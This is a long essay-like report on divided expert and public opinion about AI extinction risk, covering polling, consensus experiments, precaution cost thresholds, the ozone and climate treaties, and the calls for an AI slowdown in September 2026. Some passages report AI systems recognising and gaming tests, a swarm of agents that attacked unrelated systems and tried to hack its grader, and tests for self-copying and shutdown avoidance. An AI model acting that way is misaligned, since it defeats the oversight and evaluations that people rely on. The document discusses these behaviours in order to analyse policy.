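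The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months later. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, in a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

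That statement commits the panel to very little, although it sounds grave. LeCun could agree with it, because nobody can guarantee that an event with a probability of 0.01% won't happen. To show that the risk is too high to ignore, the panel would have to explain why the lack of a guarantee is worse for AI than for any other powerful new technology.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and signed both the 2023 statement and the one on superintelligence. He is one of the most cited scientists in the world and an obvious choice for each role, so this is not improper. But a citizen who hears the same warning from two open letters, an international report and a UN panel may think that four separate groups arrived at it, when the groups overlap and Bengio helped to lead two of them.

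### The proposal for a scientific conference

Bommasani, who also helped write the International AI Safety Report, says policymakers need scientists to do three things: produce evidence, bring it together, and form a consensus about what it means. Thousands of papers produce evidence, and he thinks the report brings it together better than anything else does. In 2025 he found that nobody was forming a consensus. The UN panel did not exist when he wrote the proposal, and its duty to review research is closer to bringing evidence together.

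Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on the job. It attracted more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has more standing among researchers than any government summit. Summits' priorities also change with the politicians who attend. At the 2023 summit, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke about threats to humanity. Two years later her successor, J. D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani suggests some modest trials: a working group that meets all year, a special category of papers for one year, and debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

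Some AI researchers expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others think of it as a normal technology. Bommasani gives three answers to the objection that they are too divided to reach a consensus. First, climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and reached a consensus only because they kept working towards one. Second, people who disagree about the future can still agree on some things, such as the need for better measurements. Third, they can agree on what they don't know and how to find out.

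The comparison with climate science is the weakest answer. Climate scientists had thermometers and ice cores, and could observe the planet warming while they debated. Researchers who disagree about extinction have no comparable measurements, and the forecasting experiments suggest that effort alone won't lead them to agree. The other two answers are better, but they don't imply that researchers will agree about extinction. Bommasani's examples are accordingly narrower, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on and which models a law should cover. President Biden's order on AI, for instance, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers defend such limits because computing power is easy to measure, and others reject them because it is a poor guide to danger. Scientists could settle much of that dispute without discussing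 extinction.

### Whether agreement about uncertainty is worth having

People with very different estimates of the risk of extinction can support the same rule if they agree on what to measure. Suppose that governments promise to halt the training of more powerful systems if an agreed test shows that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project gave about a 1% chance that testers would find this by 2030. If a halt cost $100 billion, they would expect the promise to cost about $1 billion, and might think that worth paying to end the argument. Someone who expects the test to come out positive would support the promise because it would stop companies in time.

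This works only if both sides trust the test before they know the result. Otherwise, sceptics will blame a positive result on bad engineering, and worriers will say a negative one means only that the AI was hiding its abilities. Agreeing on the test in advance would also supply some of the shared standards of evidence that AI experts lack and that Miller thinks a consensus needs.

Relying on a shared measurement can also lead everyone to the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can increasingly recognise tests, so a whole profession might agree that a dangerous system is safe because it passed. Companies would also have a reason to train their models to pass, which would make the tests a less reliable measure of safety (Goodhart's law). An agreement about tests therefore needs to include a way of checking them, such as giving testers a model secretly trained to misbehave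 and seeing whether they notice.

It is easier to agree on what is unknown, but that agreement is less useful for deciding what to do. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both warn that clear evidence may arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work. Sceptics and worriers could accept all of this and still disagree about what to do. Worriers would sign the *Statement on Superintelligence* because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, while sceptics would refuse because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Their disagreement would be about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and computer scientists have no more authority on that question than anyone else affected.

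## Polls and experiments on public belief

Pollsters have asked the public about the risk from AI, though most people have never read an argument about superintelligence. On 13–15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that another 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent. The word "terrified" overstates this result, since only 37% chose either of the two most alarming answers.

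Someone who sees a moderate risk of human extinction presumably thinks it too high to ignore. The 17% seem to go much further and think catastrophe is nearly certain, which hardly any expert believes. Some of them may have meant only that they were almost certain it was possible, since the news reports describe a question about what AI "could" do.

Other polls that month also found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

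In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026 in which only 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

| Poll | When | What people judged | Result |
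|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

The first two rows probably differ because the pollsters asked different people slightly different questions, not because half of the people who expected doom changed their minds within eight months. Adults who are not registered to vote may worry more, and some people may think that AI could "destroy" humanity without killing everyone.

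Americans also worry about AI more than people in most other countries. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew did not ask about extinction, but the differences are large enough that a majority view in the United States may not be a majority view worldwide.

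### What the wording does to the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how they are asked. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When others saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller.

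The institute changed both the examples and the answer format, so either could have caused the difference. Few people have a probability of extinction in mind before someone asks for it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 5 because it is a small number. If the question includes a list of freak accidents, the same person may realise that 5% is one in twenty and write something far smaller. The AI researchers' median of 5% could also depend on how the question was asked.

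Pollsters can avoid the problem by offering words instead of numbers, as Politico did, but the words don't correspond to fixed probabilities. A "moderate" risk of rain might be 40%, while a "moderate" risk of a plane crash might be one in ten thousand.

Small changes in a verb may matter as well. In an earlier YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race", far below Quinnipiac's 73%, even though YouGov asked about all technology and not only AI. People may have become more worried between the two polls, but it is also easier to be concerned about what AI "could potentially" threaten than about what a technology "will" do.

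Support for policies also depends on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Depending on the question cited, an advocate could therefore truthfully report that as few as 21% or as many as 63% of the public wants AI development to stop.

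The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked people whether they agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed. Some 84% agreed. This wording can raise agreement because it combines two claims, and people who are unsure tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Still, the institute's eight questions on federal oversight, which were worded in different ways, all produced majorities of between 59% and 78%. Support for some oversight is much less sensitive to wording than any estimate of extinction risk.

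The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only chance variation in who is selected to respond. For Politico's poll it was 2.2 points, far smaller than the effects of wording. Even so, this chance variation can produce a change that makes headlines. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month before. With about 1,300 respondents in each poll, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

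Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the opposite pattern in June and July: 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The questions differed, but the institute also surveyed people who had signed themselves up for online surveys, while Annenberg used a randomly chosen panel. Pew has found that self-selected panels are especially unreliable for young adults, so Annenberg's result is probably more accurate.

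### How firm the opinions are

Annenberg also questioned most of the same people twice, about four months apart, which can show whether they had real opinions or were answering at random. Their two answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.66 for their answers about how often they used AI. So people were about as consistent in judging AI's future as in describing their own habits, though the calculation leaves out about 150 people, many of whom had presumably answered "not sure" at least once.

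This suggests that people have a fairly stable general feeling about AI. Their estimates of the chance of extinction, which Annenberg did not ask about, could still change each time they are asked.

Many people also expect both harm and benefit from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, but only 19% expected it to help the economy.

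### What people are afraid of

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Safety researchers usually mean the second danger when they talk about misalignment. A majority that worries about human survival may therefore agree with the researchers' conclusion for a different reason.

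Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed some of the people who were polled. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher who uses AI to write assignments, was worried about what it does to children. A few interviews can't show how common such reasons are, but nobody in the article mentioned instrumental convergence or the difficulty of verifying a model's goals.

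Americans have patchy knowledge of what current AI systems can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, tested this knowledge and placed three in five people in its middle category. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to avoid being shut down. High scorers were more likely to think the risks were a good reason not to develop advanced AI.

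Using AI seems to have the opposite effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Neither result shows what would happen if everyone learned more, because people chose how much to learn and how often to use AI.

Polls have found both distrust of AI leaders and belief that their warnings are sincere. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. These results can be consistent, because people may believe even a speaker they distrust when that speaker warns against their own product.

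### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, while 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off their list. This implies that about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Expecting extinction apparently makes a voter hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority.

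Some respondents who say AI is likely to cause extinction probably don't mean it literally and are using "likely" to express a mood. A person who truly expected their children to die because of AI would surely rank it above the price of petrol. But there are also other reasons for leaving AI off a list of two issues.

The danger from AI feels remote to many people. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Data centres are easier to see, which helps explain why opinion about them moved so quickly. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

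Voters may also see little point in naming a problem that no politician offers to solve. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Theusch told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI. Someone who feels this way may worry about AI but still base their vote on healthcare.

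Everyday problems also tend to top lists of concerns, as they did when the London team asked AI researchers for their greatest worry. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities just before the November 2026 midterm elections.

Some 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But a politician who ignores them may lose few votes, because AI is a low priority for them and they will decide how to vote on other grounds. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks this could change suddenly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court actually overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

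### Democrats and Republicans

President Trump dismissed the extinction warnings in September and opposed slowing AI down. If his supporters took their view of AI from him, they should have become less worried than Democrats. They are less worried, but the size of the gap depends on the question.

| What people said | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
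| The same | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should address (AI Policy Institute) | June | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | September | 70%* | 60%* | 10 |
| AI development should pause (Politico) | September | 58%* | 44%* | 14 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)) | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
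| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

\* People who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

No pollster in the table asked the same question before and after Trump's remarks, so these figures can't show whether he changed anybody's mind. The September gaps look large next to the AI Policy Institute's figure from June, but Annenberg found an equally large gap over regulation in the spring, long before the remarks.

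The parties disagree less about whether the danger exists than about how serious or urgent it is. Most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and the respondents who answered "almost certain" were evenly split between the two sides. Climate change divides Americans far more. In 2022, Pew found that 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans considered it a major threat. Opinion on AI could still become similarly partisan, because concern about climate change also used to be more evenly shared.

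### Whether learning what experts think changes minds

Climate campaigners have long hoped to overcome this division by telling people how strongly scientists agree. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues call the idea behind this approach the gateway belief model. Many people underestimate how many climate scientists think that humans are warming the planet. According to the model, learning the true figure makes them more convinced that climate change is real, caused by people and worrying, and these beliefs make them more willing to support action.

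In an experiment published in 2015, van der Linden's team asked 1,104 Americans for their views on climate change, showed most of them a message that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening, and then asked again. People who saw the message raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more convinced of climate change, more worried about it, and more supportive of action.

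Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studies how people form beliefs about risk, reanalysed the data and objected that this last pattern does not show that the message worked. People who are generally open to persuasion might raise all their answers at once, whatever prompted the change. The direct test is to compare people who saw the message with those who did not, and Kahan found no significant difference in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

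A chain of this kind should produce only a small effect. Suppose the message raises a person's estimate of agreement by 13 points, each of those points raises belief by 0.2 points, and each point of belief raises support for action by 0.3 points. Belief then rises by 2.6 points and support by less than one point. An experiment with about a thousand people could easily miss effects that small.

Larger studies have since found such effects. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Messages about consensus shifted people's perception of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a test of the 97% message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It shifted perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and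 beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but had no direct effect on support for public action. An effect of 0.10 means the average person who saw the message was more convinced than about 54% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Defenders of the model can point out that these people saw only one short message, that it is easy to repeat, and that it worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less. It did not widen the gap between conservatives and liberals. Kahan's deeper worry is that people decide who counts as an expert partly by what the expert concludes. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 2011, people read about a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and were much more likely to call him an expert when his conclusion suited their cultural outlook. A Trump voter and a Harris voter might similarly hear about the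 same survey of AI researchers and disagree about whether AI researchers are the relevant experts.

### Messages about AI

There is no 97% consensus that AI threatens humanity's existence, so nobody could honestly send the climate message about AI. A truthful message would have to describe a divided field, and its effect would depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%. A campaigner who wanted to frighten people could accurately say that at least half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or more, while a lobbyist who wanted to calm them could just as accurately say that at least half put it at 5% or less.

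Showing people the full distribution of expert opinion should make some more worried and others less. The fifth of Americans who see almost no risk would learn that many researchers take it seriously, while people who are almost certain of doom would learn that very few researchers agree with them. If the gateway belief model holds for AI, a message like this would bring the public's views closer together but might not raise average worry. No well-known experiment has tested this.

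Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect of warnings in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it already does or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, although critics of extinction warnings had feared they would. Participants remained much more worried about those harms than about extinction. Field's much smaller experiment with AI researchers had found no clear effect.

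Headlines can raise concern without giving readers new evidence. A person who becomes more worried after seeing one may have learned that experts are alarmed, or may just have the subject on their mind. To help separate these explanations, researchers could measure the effect again a month later and compare a well-supported warning with an equally dramatic but baseless one.

The news about AI in September 2026 was a kind of uncontrolled experiment on public opinion. According to Reuters, 69% of Americans followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Yet Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. Because that question was about daily life rather than survival, people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

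### Whether a majority that is right knows it

If the risk from AI really is too high to ignore, most Americans are right about it, though few of them have followed the evidence. Not having followed it doesn't by itself stop them from knowing that the risk is too high. A patient who takes blood-pressure pills on a doctor's advice can know that high blood pressure is dangerous without having read a clinical trial. The doctor's word is a good reason to believe it because the doctor would have said something else if the trials had turned out differently.

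The same test applies to three people who tell a pollster that the risk is moderate. One is thinking of *The Terminator*, which would be just as frightening if engineers had already solved the alignment problem. Another distrusts big technology companies and would say the same about anything they made. The third has noticed that several leading AI scientists warn of the danger, even though some of them stand to lose money or influence by doing so, and that others of equal standing disagree. Only this person, who reasoned from the experts' views, knows that the risk is too high to ignore.

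Nobody has counted how many people are like each of the three. About half of Americans think the AI leaders' warnings are sincere, so many could have at least part of the third person's reason. The climate experiments are less encouraging, because if people's beliefs barely change when they learn what experts think, those beliefs probably don't rest mainly on expert opinion. But many participants had heard the climate message for years, and it had more effect on those who hadn't. Views about AI may depend more on experts, now or in the future. Researchers could test this by telling some people about a real advance in controlling AI and others about a real failure. If the public responds to evidence, the first group should become less worried and the second more worried.

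People who are almost certain of doom don't pass the test, even if they turn out to be right. Almost all the experts they might rely on disagree with them, so they would need very good arguments of their own.

The size of the 63% majority in Politico's poll adds almost nothing to the case that AI is dangerous. The roughly 1,300 people in that majority had mostly seen the same few news stories, so their judgments were far from independent. A scientist who doubts the risk therefore has no reason to change their mind because of the poll.

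Polls matter more for the value judgement in "too high to ignore", where scientists have no special authority. Quinnipiac's respondents overwhelmingly accepted slower progress in AI in exchange for safety standards, though nobody had told them how much slower it might be.

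## Whether action has needed unanimity

Most Americans want more caution about AI, and so do many researchers. Societies have acted on dangers before while some experts still denied them, so the remaining disagreement need not prevent action, though agreement alone has seldom been enough.

### Letting a view stand

Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity doesn't give outsiders grounds for distrusting a group of scientists, though other things sometimes do. They think a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when it includes a minority the others can't simply dismiss. If outsiders demand unanimity, scientists have a reason to hide their disagreements, as the American geneticists did in 1956.

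Beatty and Moore propose "deliberative acceptance", a version of the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance. The tenth friend at the river offers joint acceptance by agreeing to treat the water as too high. Under deliberative acceptance, the friends would also hear the tenth one out and report the disagreement accurately. They might tell the next party, "Nine of us thought it was too high. The tenth, who grew up here, thought the level was already falling." The next party can act on this as easily as on "we all thought it was too high", and learns more from it.

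Courts already work in a similar way. Five judges can outvote four, and the court publishes the dissent with the judgment. A vote alone would settle the case, but judges could vote without listening to each other's reasons. The exchange of reasons that Beatty and Moore care about happens mostly in the hearing and the written opinions.

Anyone who profits from delay can exploit a published dissent, as tobacco companies did, and somebody has to decide which dissenting minorities deserve a hearing. But it is usually worse for a group to hide dissent, because people who discover it later will wonder what else the group has hidden.

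*Should We Aim for Consensus?* recommends a method that would let a panel including both Hinton and LeCun state that the risk is too high to ignore and print LeCun's reasons for rejecting that claim. LeCun would have to accept only that the panel had considered his reasons properly and that the statement was the panel's view. The International AI Safety Report partly matches this method, but its disclaimer doesn't identify who disagrees with what.

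### When a precaution is worth its cost

People can also agree on an action without agreeing on any statement about the risk. Suppose a precaution costs a share c of everything at stake and removes a fraction r of the risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, then taking it prevents an expected loss of p × r. It is worthwhile if

p × r > c, which is the same as p > c / r

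With a cost of 0.5% and a risk reduction of 25%, the threshold is 0.5 / 25, or 2%.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected loss the precaution prevents | Worth a cost of 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1% | No, it costs five times too much |
| 5% | 1.25% | Yes, two and a half times over |
| 50% | 12.5% | Yes, 25 times over |

People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and at 50% could still vote the same way. Someone who put it at 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament, would vote against them.

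These alliances depend on how much the precaution costs. If it cost 2%, the threshold would rise to 8%, and the person at 5% would stop supporting it. If it cost only 0.05%, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and all three would support it. People who will never agree about the danger can therefore still support the same measure if it is cheap enough. If it is expensive, they have to argue about the probabilities again.

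The calculation assumes that people care only about the average result. Someone who would pay extra to avoid the worst outcome, as most people do when they insure a house, should act at a lower probability.

### Disputes about the cost and the benefit

The values of c and r are as uncertain as p. Suppose the precaution delays advanced AI by two years. About 60 million people die each year, and an optimist might think that AI will soon prevent a third of those deaths. If so, the delay would result in 40 million additional deaths, about 0.5% of the people now alive. Someone who expects AI to produce few cures would put the number close to zero. Someone who also counts future generations would get a smaller percentage, because the 40 million would be divided by a far larger total.

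International competition makes r even harder to estimate. Suppose the United States slows down. If China does too, the risk falls by 25%. If China carries on, the less cautious side takes the lead and the risk rises by 10%. With q as the probability that China joins in,

r = 25% × q − 10% × (1 − q)

If q is 50%, r is 7.5%, and the threshold for a measure that costs 0.5% rises from 2% to 6.7%, so the person at 5% now votes no. If q is below about 29%, slowing down makes the catastrophe more likely, so no estimate of the danger, however high, can justify it. Two people who both put p(doom) at 50% could therefore disagree about a slowdown because one trusts China to join and the other doesn't.

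The 25% and 10% are invented. Someone who thinks any country's superintelligence would be equally uncontrollable would replace the 10% with zero, in which case a slowdown by one country never increases the risk, though it may achieve very little.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research while leaving people free to use today's safe systems. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such a deal could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

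### The ozone treaty

Governments have acted on a global danger while its science was still unsettled. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly revised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether CFCs, winds or the solar cycle had caused it.

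On 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. On the same day, a NASA aircraft flew into the hole and recorded ozone falling steeply where chlorine monoxide, a product of CFCs, rose. The negotiators signed without these measurements, which were some of the best evidence yet that CFCs were to blame.

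They did have evidence, though. In an international assessment published the year before, about 150 scientists had concluded that continued CFC emissions would deplete the ozone layer. Scientists widely agreed on that narrow claim, but agreed much less on how large the loss would be, how soon it would come or what had caused the hole.

Industry was divided and partly unconvinced. American producers supported an international limit on CFCs in 1986, partly because they feared that their own government would otherwise regulate them but not their European competitors. But in early March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest producer, told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a panel organised by NASA had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Developed countries ended almost all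 production by 1996. In 2009, 22 years after the first signatures, the Montreal Protocol became one of the first treaties that every country in the world had ratified.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect without every country, once eleven countries accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so staying out was expensive. If members couldn't agree on tighter limits on chemicals already covered, a large majority could impose the limits on all of them.

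Acting was also cheap relative to the expected benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an official American estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. Assuming those benefits depended on the theory being right, the United States should have acted alone if it thought the theory was more than about 1.5% likely to be true. With such a low threshold, the scientists' remaining disagreements made little difference to the decision.

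### Climate change

Climate scientists have agreed far more closely than ozone scientists had in 1987, but governments have done less about climate change than they did about ozone. In a 2004 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts on climate change and found none that rejected the view that people were warming the planet. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues rated 11,944 abstracts. About two thirds took no position on the cause of warming, but 97% of the rest agreed that it was human activity. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues checked a random sample of 3,000 newer papers and found four that expressed doubt about the human cause.

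Counting papers is different from polling scientists, and critics have objected to leaving out the two thirds of papers that took no position. But authors rarely restate what their readers already accept, and surveys of climate scientists have produced similar figures.

Governments signed a United Nations convention on climate change in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved, by 95 votes to none, that the country should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy or that set no emissions limits for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed that December, set limits only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it.

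Sunstein attributes the contrast with ozone to the costs. One estimate at the time was that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, or none if it acted alone. On those figures, a government that cared only about its own country would not have found the treaty worthwhile even if it had been certain about the science. A less selfish government could have reached the opposite conclusion, because most of Kyoto's benefits would have gone to other countries and later generations. Estimates of climate damage have also risen since then.

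Members of the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined governments can weaken or block a text. Some of the best progress has come from engineers and manufacturers, who made electricity from new solar plants more than 80% cheaper during the 2010s. This lowered the cost of cutting emissions for governments that had found it too high.

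The comparison suggests that a low price, few producers, a substitute product and a penalty for staying outside the treaty did more to protect the ozone layer than agreement among scientists did. AI has some of these features. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and very few can make the chips those models need. But no company sells a safe substitute for superintelligence, and governments badly want its military and economic benefits. A 97% consensus on AI would therefore probably not be enough to produce a treaty.

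### September 2026

Disagreements about cost and competition became at least as important as the disagreement about danger when Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on them, though Coxon did not call it fake. In that account, the companies' researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible AI lab. If several companies believed this about themselves, each would have the same reason to race, which is to protect the world from the others.

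Hubinger replied on X with an estimate of more than 10%, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that on the Wednesday, the day after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The argument had reached Congress by Thursday, though Sanders had long favoured regulating AI.

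In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress and gives two reasons why he thinks the companies' existing precautions are no longer enough. First, since about the summer, AI has been advancing much faster because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe by some definitions but far from extinction, so a reader can accept this part of the argument while thinking p(doom) is negligible.

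The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and find ways to verify that everyone complies.

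Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting" model training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because trying to learn about alignment from the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of the threshold, he is arguing that r has risen since 2023, though he gives no figure for it, because researchers now have something useful to do with the time.

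He also takes the harm of delay seriously. In the essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay of a year or two would mean more deaths like his father's.

Amodei's competitors endorsed the proposal within two days. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* lists Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among its supporters. Amodei had joined more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies in a similar appeal in July, but this time the heads of four rival developers backed a slowdown. If each company would slow down once it expected the others to, their public support should have created enough common knowledge to start.

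Even if AI companies agreed unanimously, they might still have to wait for a government that didn't agree. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

### The sceptics

Some people thought the warnings were advertising, a charge Coxon rejected, according to the Associated Press. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) was ruder, opening with the claim that Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country".

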